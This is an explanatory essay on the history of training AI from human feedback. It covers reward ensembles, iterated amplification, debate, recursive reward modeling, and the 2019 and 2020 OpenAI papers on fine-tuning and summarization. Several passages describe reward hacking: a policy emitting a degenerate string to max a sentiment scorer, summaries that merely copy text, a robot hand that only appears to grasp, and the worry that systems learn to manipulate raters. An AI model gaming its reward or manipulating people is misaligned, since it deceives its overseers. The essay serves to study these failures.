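The match is weaker in two other ways. The predictors began untrained, just as the policy did, and learned most of what they knew from comparisons of the policy's own behaviour, whereas the word "first" in the account suggests that the simple models already existed before they were used as teachers. The predictors also had no skill at the games to pass on, since they could only score play.

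On Enduro and Ant, policies trained on human feedback outperformed policies trained on the true reward, which the researchers attributed to what people had chosen to reward.

The number of reward models seems to have been a minor design choice. Christiano and colleagues introduced the ensemble as one of several modifications to a basic approach that needs only one reward model. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari policies with a single reward model, using the same kind of comparisons and human demonstrations. These policies did better than plain imitation of the demonstrations in most of the nine games.

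## Iterated amplification: copies of a model help to train its successor, 2016-2018

The 2017 system depended on people who could watch two short clips and tell which was better. For some tasks, nobody can make that kind of comparison. In their 2018 paper on amplification, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei call such tasks "beyond human scale". Their examples include making economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these jobs alone or take in enough information to judge whether a machine has done them well. The results may show this after several years, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that arrives so late.

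Developers usually fall back on something measurable that tends to go along with what they want. The 2018 paper gives the example of people's reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system trained heavily to raise reported satisfaction may learn to make things look better than they are, or to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

Iterated amplification builds the training signal from smaller judgments. OpenAI's 2018 blog post announcing the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, uses the example of defending a computer network. A person who can't do the whole job can still split it into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The person can also do very small pieces, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. AI systems learn the small pieces from the person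 and then help the person with larger ones.

### The proposal of 2016

Christiano had described the idea two years earlier in *Capability amplification* (2016), which proposed a procedure that turns a weak system into a better one by using it many times. Suppose a question-answering system A can't say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it three easier questions: how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person then answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. Christiano called the improved system A⁺, which here is the person and A working together. It can answer a question that A alone could not, although A has learned nothing new.

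A⁺ is slow, so the next step is to train a new system that performs well without all the extra calls. Christiano set out the sequence informally:

1. Start with A₀, a system that does nothing.
2. Amplify it to get A₀⁺, which at this stage is just the person.
3. Define a reward function and use it to train a new agent, A₁, which is better than A₀.
4. Amplify A₁ to get A₁⁺, and repeat.

From the second round on, copies of a weaker agent help a person train a stronger one. Compared with the 2017 ensemble, this is closer to the story in which a group of simple models trained a more capable one, but in 2016 it was only a plan. Christiano's January 2017 slides described the goal as "bootstrapping reward functions" and linked to code for a version called ALBA.

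*Iterated Amplification*, a short definition by Pace and Bird Concept on the AI Alignment Forum, comes closer still. In it, developers first build weak AIs that behave as intended, then use each new AI to build a slightly smarter one. The definition leaves out the person who coordinates the copies, so someone who read nothing else could easily conclude that the models did the teaching by themselves.

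In 2016 Christiano thought the problem was probably a poor choice for machine learning researchers and better suited to philosophers. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he compared amplification to the way the Go program AlphaGo Zero was trained. AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to suggest moves, and a search procedure used the network many times to look ahead and choose better moves. The network then trained to imitate the search's choices, which made the next search stronger. Christiano suggested that researchers could test ideas for amplification on AlphaGo Zero's design.

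The 2018 paper acknowledges a gap in the comparison with Go. The rules of Go determine who won, which gives the search an external goal. Amplification has no such score, so its goal is defined only by how the person splits up questions and combines the answers.

### Four processes at once

The 2018 paper turned the proposal into a training procedure for a model that answers questions. It has four components:

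- **X**, the agent, is the model being trained.
- **H**, the expert, is a person who splits questions into parts and combines the answers.
- **$\text{Amplify}^H(X)$** is the team made up of H and several copies of X.
- **H′**, the human predictor, is a second model that learns to imitate H.

Four processes run at the same time:

1. H and the copies of X answer questions together. H asks a subquestion, a copy of X answers it, and after a fixed number of rounds H gives a final answer. A program records every decision H makes.
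2. H′ trains on these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place, and the new team, $\text{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$, answers many more questions without a person.
4. X trains on those questions and answers by supervised learning, so that it can give the final answer directly.

The person takes part only in the first process. H′ saves human time, as a reward model does in RLHF, but it predicts how a person would break a problem into parts rather than which output they would prefer.

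X starts out answering at random, so at first it is no help to H. But H can answer a few easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to easy subquestions to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer in turn. Because X keeps changing, the behaviour it is trained to copy changes too. To make training more stable, Christiano and colleagues used copies of X whose weights were a running average over roughly the last 1,000 batches of training data.

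The method also allows questions about material too long for one person to read, such as a hundred-page design document. X takes the whole document as input, while H looks only at small parts and asks X about the rest.

### Eight applications of a permutation

One of the test tasks shows how the splitting works. A permutation is a rule that rearranges a set of items. Take this rule for eight items:

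| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves to | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The question is where item 1 ends up after eight applications of the rule. H first asks where it ends up after four. A copy of X answers 4, since the path is 1 → 3 → 8 → 6 → 4. H then asks where item 4 ends up after four more applications, and a copy answers 6, since the path is 4 → 1 → 3 → 8 → 6. H gives 6 as the final answer. H only had to know that eight is four plus four, and did not follow any of the eight steps.

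In symbols, with σ for the rule and σᵏ for *k* applications of it, H uses

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma\big(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))\big)$$

The second formula covers odd numbers. For nine applications, H would look up where item 6 goes next and answer 4. H can look up any single step and always gets the correct answer.

X can handle four applications because it learned from a team that split four into two and two. Before that, it learned to handle two from H, who looked up both steps. Without training X along the way, people would have to do all the splitting, and 32 applications would take 31 people, each asking two questions. The trained X answers directly. It may also use a different method from the team's, since it learns only from the final answers.

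Mistakes add up as the questions get harder. If X is right 95% of the time about four applications, and its mistakes are independent, the team will be right about eight applications roughly 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw this pattern in training, where the team was slightly less accurate at each new level than X was at the level below. X was always less accurate than the team on questions of equal difficulty, because it was learning to imitate the team.

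### Which expert is weak

The "weak expert" in the paper's title is H, the person, who can't do the whole task alone. The helpers are copies of X, so they are the same size as the model they help to train and about as skilled.

Over a whole training run, weaker early copies of X help to train a much stronger later X, but only because H, or an H′ that has learned from H, coordinates them. Without H or H′, the copies would have no way to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

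### Five tasks, with a program in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small puzzles with known solutions. They wrote a program to play the part of H, so no person split any questions. OpenAI's post describes the method in terms of human demonstrations, but adds that using real people "introduces complications, so we haven't done this yet".

| Task | Typical question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
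| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* applications? | Two questions about half as many applications, plus one step if *k* is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that depends on two others? | Ask for the two values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of all entries that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
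| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point to another? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model by supervised learning on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Even the shortest-path task, which made the most calls to the program, needed at least 400 times fewer calls than that. Amplification was meant to match supervised learning without access to the correct answers, and it roughly did. X learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown in training.

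Amplification saved the expert work but didn't save computation. X still trained on a huge number of answers, but H′ and the copies of X produced them. Generating these answers roughly doubled the computation per question, because each one took between three and ten calls to both models. The researchers also made the puzzles harder in stages, from size 8 to size 64, moving on whenever X predicted these answers at least 85% of the time. Supervised learning also needed staged training, so the stages didn't give amplification an advantage.

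The shortest-path task needed a less obvious decomposition. The program could check whether two points were directly connected, but it had no simple rule for finding the best first step. It collected two candidate steps, using X's guesses or random neighbours, and chose between them using X's distance estimates. X therefore improved by comparing its own guesses, starting from little more than random steps.

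### What the experiments left out

Christiano and colleagues listed four ways in which they had simplified the problem:

- **The splitting was easy.** A program did it, so the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether H′ could learn to imitate them when they do.
- **The tasks had checkable answers.** This made the experiments cheap to run and score, but the method is meant for tasks where nobody can check the answer.
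- **X learned by imitation.** For many important uses, the researchers expected to learn a reward function from the team and train X to maximise it.
- **The training questions already covered the subquestions.** In a realistic setting, the designers would have to work out which subquestions might come up and make sure X trained on them too.

The third item would bring the method much closer to RLHF, since X would then learn from the team's judgments through a reward model. None of the 2018 experiments did this, but OpenAI's post connects the method to the earlier work on human feedback "by implementing a reward prediction system". The closest component in the experiments is H′, which predicts H's decisions and gives no rewards.

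The method would probably save less human work on real tasks. Christiano and colleagues expected to need many more human decisions, and thought H′ might need to be a high-quality language model. They still expected learning to split a task to be easier than learning the whole task, because H has help from X.

### Whether real tasks come apart

Christiano and colleagues defended their main assumption, that the team can do better than a single copy of X, by noting that human organisations often outperform individuals. To choose between two designs for a public transport system, a person could ask separate copies to compare the designs' usefulness, cost and risks. Copies of X should also be easier to manage than employees, because they have no conflicting interests and can work one after another.

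They added that the team only has to be slightly better than X. If ten copies did 10% better than one, they would still provide a useful training signal. The total gain over many rounds depends on how well X copies the team. If performance is a single score and X copies the team perfectly, gains of 10% multiply the score by about 2.6 over ten rounds. If X reaches only 95% of the team's score each time, the factor falls to about 1.55. At 90%, X gets slightly worse with every round.

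Christiano had raised the main objection himself in *Capability amplification*. He gave the example of a group of people asked to write a very good textbook on general relativity, where each person works for only one day and has never studied calculus. No one would have time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who would still have to write correct sentences about it. He wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem."

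Hubinger (2020) put the objection more generally in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. If training worked perfectly, amplification would end with a model that imitates an enormous tree of people consulting one another. The method should keep up with other ways of building AI if people can always break a hard task into easier ones, but it will fall short if solving hard problems takes flashes of insight that such a tree can't reproduce. Hubinger noted that only the people who supply the training data need to be able to break tasks down, and developers can choose and train those people.

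In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the research institute MIRI who has long argued that advanced AI will be very hard to control, wrote that he could not see any concrete setup in which all the parts of the plan work at once. He also questioned the comparison with Go. He argued that researchers understand AlphaGo's search procedure and know that they can feed its results into further rounds of search, but don't have a similar understanding of what happens when a person coordinates many copies of a learned model.

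*ALBA: can you be “aligned” at increased “capacity”?* considers a reward function that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people have thought of. A more capable agent could bring about circumstances that nobody has considered, so it is unclear what it would mean for that agent to be as well aligned as a weaker one.

The five puzzles can't settle any of these arguments, because the researchers chose tasks that they already knew how to split.

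### Debate and recursive reward modeling

Two other proposals from 2018 also use AI systems to help people judge work that is too hard for them. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and each agent is trained to win.

In the paper's example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports beforehand, because each agent has a reason to expose the weak points in the other's case. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

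Irving and colleagues illustrated this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks how many are below 500, and she correctly says 95. Her two answers imply 74 primes between 500 and 1,000, but there are 73, so Bob challenges that half. After about ten such steps the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

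*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) also described one small experiment in which the judge was a program. It had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels of the image. When two agents competed to convince it by showing it pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The experiment shows that a weak judge can learn something from competing agents, but showing pixels is very different from arguing in words. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested free-text debates on human judges who had limited access to the source material, and found that debate helped them reach the truth.

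Debate could also use a weaker model to supply the training signal. People wouldn't have time to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues suggested using people's verdicts to train reward predictors, as in the 2017 work, which would then judge most of the debates. They argued that these predictors need not be as smart as the debaters, because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

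*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, proposes the other method, recursive reward modeling. Developers first train an agent with ordinary reward modeling on a task that people can judge. That agent then helps a person judge the next agent, which works on a harder task, and so on. For instance, an agent trained to check calculations could help a person judge an engineering plan. The helpers are earlier agents, whereas in amplification they are copies of the agent in training.

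Leike and colleagues assumed that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. They acknowledged that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as finding it, but argued that it holds if the person also asks for an explanation. They presented the proposal as a research direction with no guarantee of success.

### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano wrote that he had expected RLHF to run into trouble when people could no longer judge a system's actions well, and had long been interested in amplification as a remedy. But before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong later. Amplification and debate also need models that can learn from expensive feedback.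 He wrote that he worked on RLHF "to try to facilitate and motivate work on fixes".

He had planned to apply RLHF to language models in the first half of 2018, and to build a first amplification prototype with language models around the end of that year. He wrote that both estimates were "about 2.5x too optimistic". Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, similarly planned to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate.

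Christiano wrote this account after ChatGPT's release, while defending his work against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI development, so he had a reason to stress the work's safety purpose. Earlier documents support his main points. His post on amplification dates from 2016, before the RLHF paper, and OpenAI wrote in 2018 that later versions of amplification would probably include feedback from real people.

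The idea of amplification came before the 2017 experiments, but the first published tests of it came more than a year after them. This order doesn't fit the account in which RLHF grew out of using a group of simple models to train a stronger one. Christiano saw RLHF as groundwork for amplification. His team at OpenAI later built a system that summarised whole books by splitting up the task. The weak-to-strong experiments of 2023 tested something different, because they left out the person who coordinates the helpers.

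## The move to language models, 2019

Christiano's first attempt to apply RLHF to language models, in mid-2017, failed. Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype with LSTMs, neural networks that read text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and keep a running memory of it. Transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and later chatbots, had not yet come out. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the prototype "didn't look promising enough to scale up".

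Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project in 2019. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because OpenAI was developing GPT-2, its main language model at the time, in parallel. In Wiblin and Harris's podcast episode *PhD or programming?* (2018), the engineer Daniel Ziegler said the safety team, which then had about six people, was trying to apply the idea behind the backflip experiment to natural language.

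Irving later explained the move to language to Filan in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). He, Christiano and Amodei had been studying safety methods in thought experiments and toy models. These methods involved people and machines discussing problems, so testing them properly required real language. He also thought that aligning AI would require language whatever the task, so making language the task as well left fewer things to work on.

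*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. The two style tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy way, or in a vividly descriptive way. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

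### The best of four

The labelers worked through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They saw a text with four possible continuations or summaries and picked the best one. Reading the text takes most of the effort, so showing four outputs makes better use of a labeler's time than showing two.

The Bradley-Terry formula extends easily to four outputs. The probability that a person picks output *b* is

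$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose the reward model gives the four outputs scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1. It then predicts that a person will pick the first with probability 0.53, each of the middle two with 0.20, and the last with 0.07. The loss is 0.63 if the person picks the first output and 2.63 if the person picks the last.

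An earlier version of the project had asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labelers often used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted during training as they got used to the policy's newer outputs.

Choosing the best of four wasn't easy either. Ziegler and colleagues measured how often two people picked the same output, which would happen 25% of the time by chance:

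| Who was compared | Positive style | Reddit summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A labeler and one of the researchers | 44% | 38% |
| Two of the researchers | 62% | 61% |

The labels therefore carried real information, but less than the researchers' own labels would have.

### One reward model, as large as the policy

The reward model and the policy both started as copies of the same 774-million-parameter language model. The researchers gave the reward model a new output layer to produce the score and trained it on the labelers' choices.

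In the 2017 Atari runs, the policy was about 26 times as large as one reward predictor, but here the two models were essentially the same size. The reward model had also learned a lot about language before its reward training began, whereas the 2017 predictors were trained from scratch.

Ziegler and colleagues tried to put the policy and the reward model into one network. This would have saved computation, and might have kept the reward model strong enough to stop the policy exploiting it. They couldn't make it work because they had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model, compared with two million practice outputs for the policy. When they trained the shared network enough on the labels, it memorised them.

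Ziegler and colleagues describe a single reward model, *r*, rather than an ensemble like the one used in 2017. Their paper never uses the word "ensemble" and gives no reason for the change. A plausible reason is the extra computing required, since three reward models of this size would have had 2.3 billion parameters between them. Their examples of how later projects might choose which outputs to show people do not include disagreement between models.

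In the 2022 interview, when he was at DeepMind, Irving discussed how much memory an ensemble of reward models would need. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters. Even if developers retrained only a fifth of them for each reward model, every copy would need 28 gigabytes, or 280 for ten copies. He and Adam Gleave had also tested ensembles of language reward models, with results that he called partly negative. The combined predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement between the models only weakly predicted how wrong they were. Irving thought this might be partly because every model started from the same pretrained one.

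### The KL penalty

The team trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The reward had two parts:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the policy's output and *r* is the reward model's score. The policy produces this output with probability π(*y*|*x*), and the starting model would produce it with probability ρ(*y*|*x*). The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

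Suppose the reward model gives a summary a score of 1.5, and the policy is 100 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. The team used a β of 0.1 for news articles, which makes the penalty 0.46 and the policy's reward 1.04. If the two models are equally likely to write the summary, there is no penalty. If the policy is less likely to write it, the reward is higher than 1.5.

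The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. For the positive style, the researchers adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near 10. The policy wrote 24 tokens at a time, so if the change was spread evenly across the tokens, the policy was about one and a half times as likely as the starting model to choose each token it wrote.

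Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to fine-tune models that generate sequences. They gave three purposes for it:

- It rewards variety, so the policy doesn't settle on a single output.
- It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned, where its scores are more reliable.
- In the style tasks, it keeps the text coherent and on topic. The labelers judged only the style.

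The last purpose matters most in practice. When the researchers removed the penalty in a test with an automatic sentiment score, the policy answered every prompt with the same string of words, including "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The scoring model rated the string 99.97% likely to be positive.

With the penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

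The best policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. If two outputs were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by one point, the better one becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1.

This formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. A 2022 paper by Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley, listed in Korbak's *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), states in its title that reinforcement learning with KL penalties "is better viewed as Bayesian inference". The formula gives the target, but training doesn't always reach it. In a test on a smaller model, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between the model and the target after two million practice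 outputs, the number used in their main experiments. More training mostly closed the gap.

### Style needed few comparisons

The style tasks worked well with 5,000 choices, all between outputs of the starting model. To evaluate the trained policies, the researchers took 1,024 passages, had each policy continue them, and counted how often a majority of three labelers preferred one policy's text:

| The policy trained on 5,000 choices, compared with | Positive style | Descriptive style |
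| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 before this training | 88% | 86% |
| A policy trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |
| A policy trained on 5,000 choices collected throughout training | 50% | 48% |
| A policy trained on a small classifier's scores | 77% | (not tested) |

Using four times as many labels or collecting new labels during training made almost no difference. Ziegler and colleagues cited Radford's earlier finding that a language model trained only to predict text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. The reward model probably needed only a few thousand labels because GPT-2 already represented much of what the reward model had to judge.

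### A small classifier as the teacher

The experiment in the last row of the table is the closest this paper comes to testing whether a simpler model can train a stronger one. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict whether an Amazon review was positive or negative, and used its score as the reward.

The classifier had six layers with a width of 512, while the policy had 36 layers with a width of 1,280. The number of parameters in a standard transformer layer is about twelve times the square of its width. By that estimate, the classifier's layers had about 19 million parameters and the policy's had about 708 million, or 37 times as many.

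The first experiments, on a 124-million-parameter policy, used the classifier in place of a person. In each comparison, it chose the text it scored higher, and a reward model learned from these choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy did nearly as well on the classifier's score as one trained on the score directly. The reward model could therefore recover a known reward from choices alone, although this took more choices than the style tasks later needed from people.

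In 77% of contexts, people preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human choices to one trained on the classifier's scores.

The published samples suggest why. In one, a character called Ailia looks up at a man called Gunnar and rises to her feet. The policy trained with the classifier continues the story with "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it," which sounds like something a happy customer would write. In the version trained on human choices, Gunnar smiles at Ailia and waits for her to smile back.

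The classifier had learned from product reviews and was now scoring fiction, so a much larger classifier trained on the same reviews might have had the same problem. We therefore can't conclude from the 77% that the classifier failed because it was small. The judges also came from the same pool of labelers whose choices had trained the other policy, which gave that policy an advantage. And the table doesn't compare the classifier's policy with the original GPT-2, so we can't tell from this figure whether training with the classifier helped at all.

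### The night the reward changed sign

During the project, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored text that the reward model scored badly. This would normally have produced nonsense, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural language as training pushed it toward the worst-scoring text.

The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Both the paper and OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describe the incident and suggest that letting any labeler stop the training could have prevented it.

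### Summaries that copy

Summarizing was harder and took 60,000 choices. Irving told Filan that the team had picked it because it seemed that a labeler could judge a summary by looking only at the article. He later decided this was wrong, because a good summary may explain jargon or convert a currency, which takes outside knowledge.

For these tasks the researchers collected choices throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017. They retrained the reward model 19 times, starting from the original language model each time. By the halfway point, they had collected three quarters of the choices they planned to gather during training.

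Labelers again compared the results on 1,024 texts:

| The policy trained on 60,000 choices, compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 before this training | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF | 80% | 74% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| A policy trained on 60,000 choices, all collected at the start | 64% | 65% |
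| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts in the fifth row, and 86% for positive style against GPT-2, where the tables have 64% and 88%.)

The policy learned to copy. It probably did not learn to summarize, since it beat human-written summaries 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the post. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, although nothing in its design was meant to make it copy. It was somewhat selective about what it copied. Its summaries began with the article's first three words for 77.6% of news articles, but for only 1.4% of those that opened with a phrase like "Winner:". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so this selectivity may not have come from the reward model.

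An advantage of copying is that a sentence taken from the article is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each policy for each kind of text. The copying policy produced 26 accurate summaries of Reddit posts and 29 of news articles. The policy with supervised fine-tuning alone produced 8 and 19, and it often swapped names or combined events wrongly. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalize copying.

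Accuracy doesn't fully explain the labelers' choices. They also preferred the first three sentences of a text to its human-written summary, 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news. The researchers disagreed, writing in OpenAI's announcement that the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. They concluded that labelers wanted to work fast, and that checking whether a summary copied the text was much quicker than judging its quality.

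The reward model had learned what the labelers rewarded, as intended. Making it as large as the policy couldn't correct a mistake in the labels. The same problem had occurred in 2017, when a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of the data, and thought that collecting labels during training had made it worse. Scale typically had about 30 minutes to return each label, so by the time it identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. The researchers planned to collect labels in batches instead, and to keep the reward model frozen while the policy trained. This gave them time to check the labels before using them, and their next project on summaries, in 2020, did much better.

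## Summarizing posts and then books, 2020-2021

Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind after the 2019 project, and Christiano took over the team. For its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the team kept one of the four earlier tasks, summarizing Reddit posts, and changed how it collected people's judgments. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies whose summaries people preferred to those the posts' own authors had written. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano describes this as polishing the 2019 result "to the point where it seemed to be production-ready".

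The team stopped training on news articles because people already like summaries made by copying an article's first few sentences. Copying works badly on Reddit posts, at least according to the new labelers, so a policy had less to gain from copying.

### Three steps, in batches

Many Reddit users end a long post with a short version of it, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues gathered 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They fine-tuned models in the style of GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, to write such summaries. From there they repeated three steps:

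1. Sample summaries of a post from several sources, including the current policy, the fine-tuned starting model and the post's author, and send pairs of them to labelers, who pick the better one.
2. Train a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. Train the policy with PPO to score well on that reward model, with a KL penalty.

Each reward model now stayed fixed until the next batch of labels came in, as the researchers had planned after 2019.

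In practice, the researchers had no systematic plan for which summaries to compare, and chose whatever seemed best at the time. They trained four generations of reward models, on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and finally 64,832 comparisons.

A fine-tuned model with 750 million parameters, smaller than any of the final policies, wrote at least one of the two summaries in every comparison of the first batch, but people judged the summaries. According to the label counts in the paper's appendix, fewer than a quarter of the final comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

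### Labels that the researchers agreed with

The 2019 labelers had rewarded copying, which the researchers thought was poor work. This time the researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few early labelers, and then wrote instructions. They hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, paid them by the hour, and trained them on examples with immediate feedback. They also ran a chat room and office hours, and fired the labelers who performed worst.

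They also changed the order of reading. Before seeing the post, labelers read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labelers then compared the two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were.

In one check, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (chance agreement would be 50%). For Reddit summaries in 2019, there had been a wide gap between the labeler-researcher and researcher-researcher rates, but it had now closed.

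Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected only one label per comparison, to get as many comparisons as possible. Throwing out the labels that labelers were less sure of made the reward model worse, so even those labels carried some information.

In 2019, labelers had preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, and the new labelers did too. The researchers looked through 143 of the new labelers' judgments and found 20 in which the labeler had rated the first three sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In 13 of these, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The human-written summaries were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.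 The researchers concluded that the labelers had been reasonable. Some of the 2019 disagreement may therefore have come from bad reference summaries rather than careless labelers.

### One reward model, as large as the policy

The final policies had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and each was trained against a single reward model of the same size. The team trained three to ten versions of each reward model from different random starting points and kept the one that best predicted held-out choices, so the 2020 system did not use an ensemble.

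Training also used another network of the same size, PPO's value function. It estimates the reward the policy can expect from a half-written summary, so that training can credit the tokens that turn out better than expected. In 2019 the value function had shared a network with the policy. Stiennon and colleagues separated the two, which worked better, and started the value function as a copy of the reward model.

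They also trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out choices by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, going from the smallest model to the largest, a little over six doublings, would raise accuracy by about 11 points.

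In one test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original summary higher only 34% of the time, compared with 75% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model had probably learned to reward the question wherever it appeared, because more than half of the training posts came from a relationships forum, where people often do ask for advice.

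These results are evidence against using a much smaller reward model as a teacher, at least when both sizes are trained on the same comparisons. The paper doesn't directly test a reward model smaller than the policy. The mismatched pairs in its appendix had larger reward models, with 6.7 billion parameters, which picked the best of many summaries written by a 1.3-billion-parameter policy.

Both sizes favoured long summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. (An appendix table gives 66%.)

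### How the trained policies did

Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posts' authors had written:

| Policy | Preferred to the author's summary |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only, 13 billion parameters | 43% |
| RLHF, 1.3 billion parameters | 61% |
| RLHF, 6.7 billion parameters | About 70% |

The small policy trained with RLHF beat a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate people's summaries. Part of the advantage came from length, since the RLHF policies wrote longer summaries, which can hold more information. Adjusting for length lowers their preference rates by about five points, to about 65% for the larger policy. Length also explains about a third of the gap between that policy and a supervised model of the same size.

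The policies did not go back to copying. In the larger policy's summaries, 46% of word pairs also appeared in the same order in the post, compared with 49% for the supervised model of the same size. The larger policy did well on news articles without any training on them. People rated its summaries 5.25 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.4 for a model of equal size fine-tuned on news summaries, although the policy's summaries were only a little over half as long.

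The summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts are easy to beat, since many are careless. The paper also did not establish whether the labelers' time would have been better spent writing good summaries for a model to imitate. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, so the team could not collect a second dataset of that size. Its follow-up on books included a small version of this comparison.

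### Over-optimization

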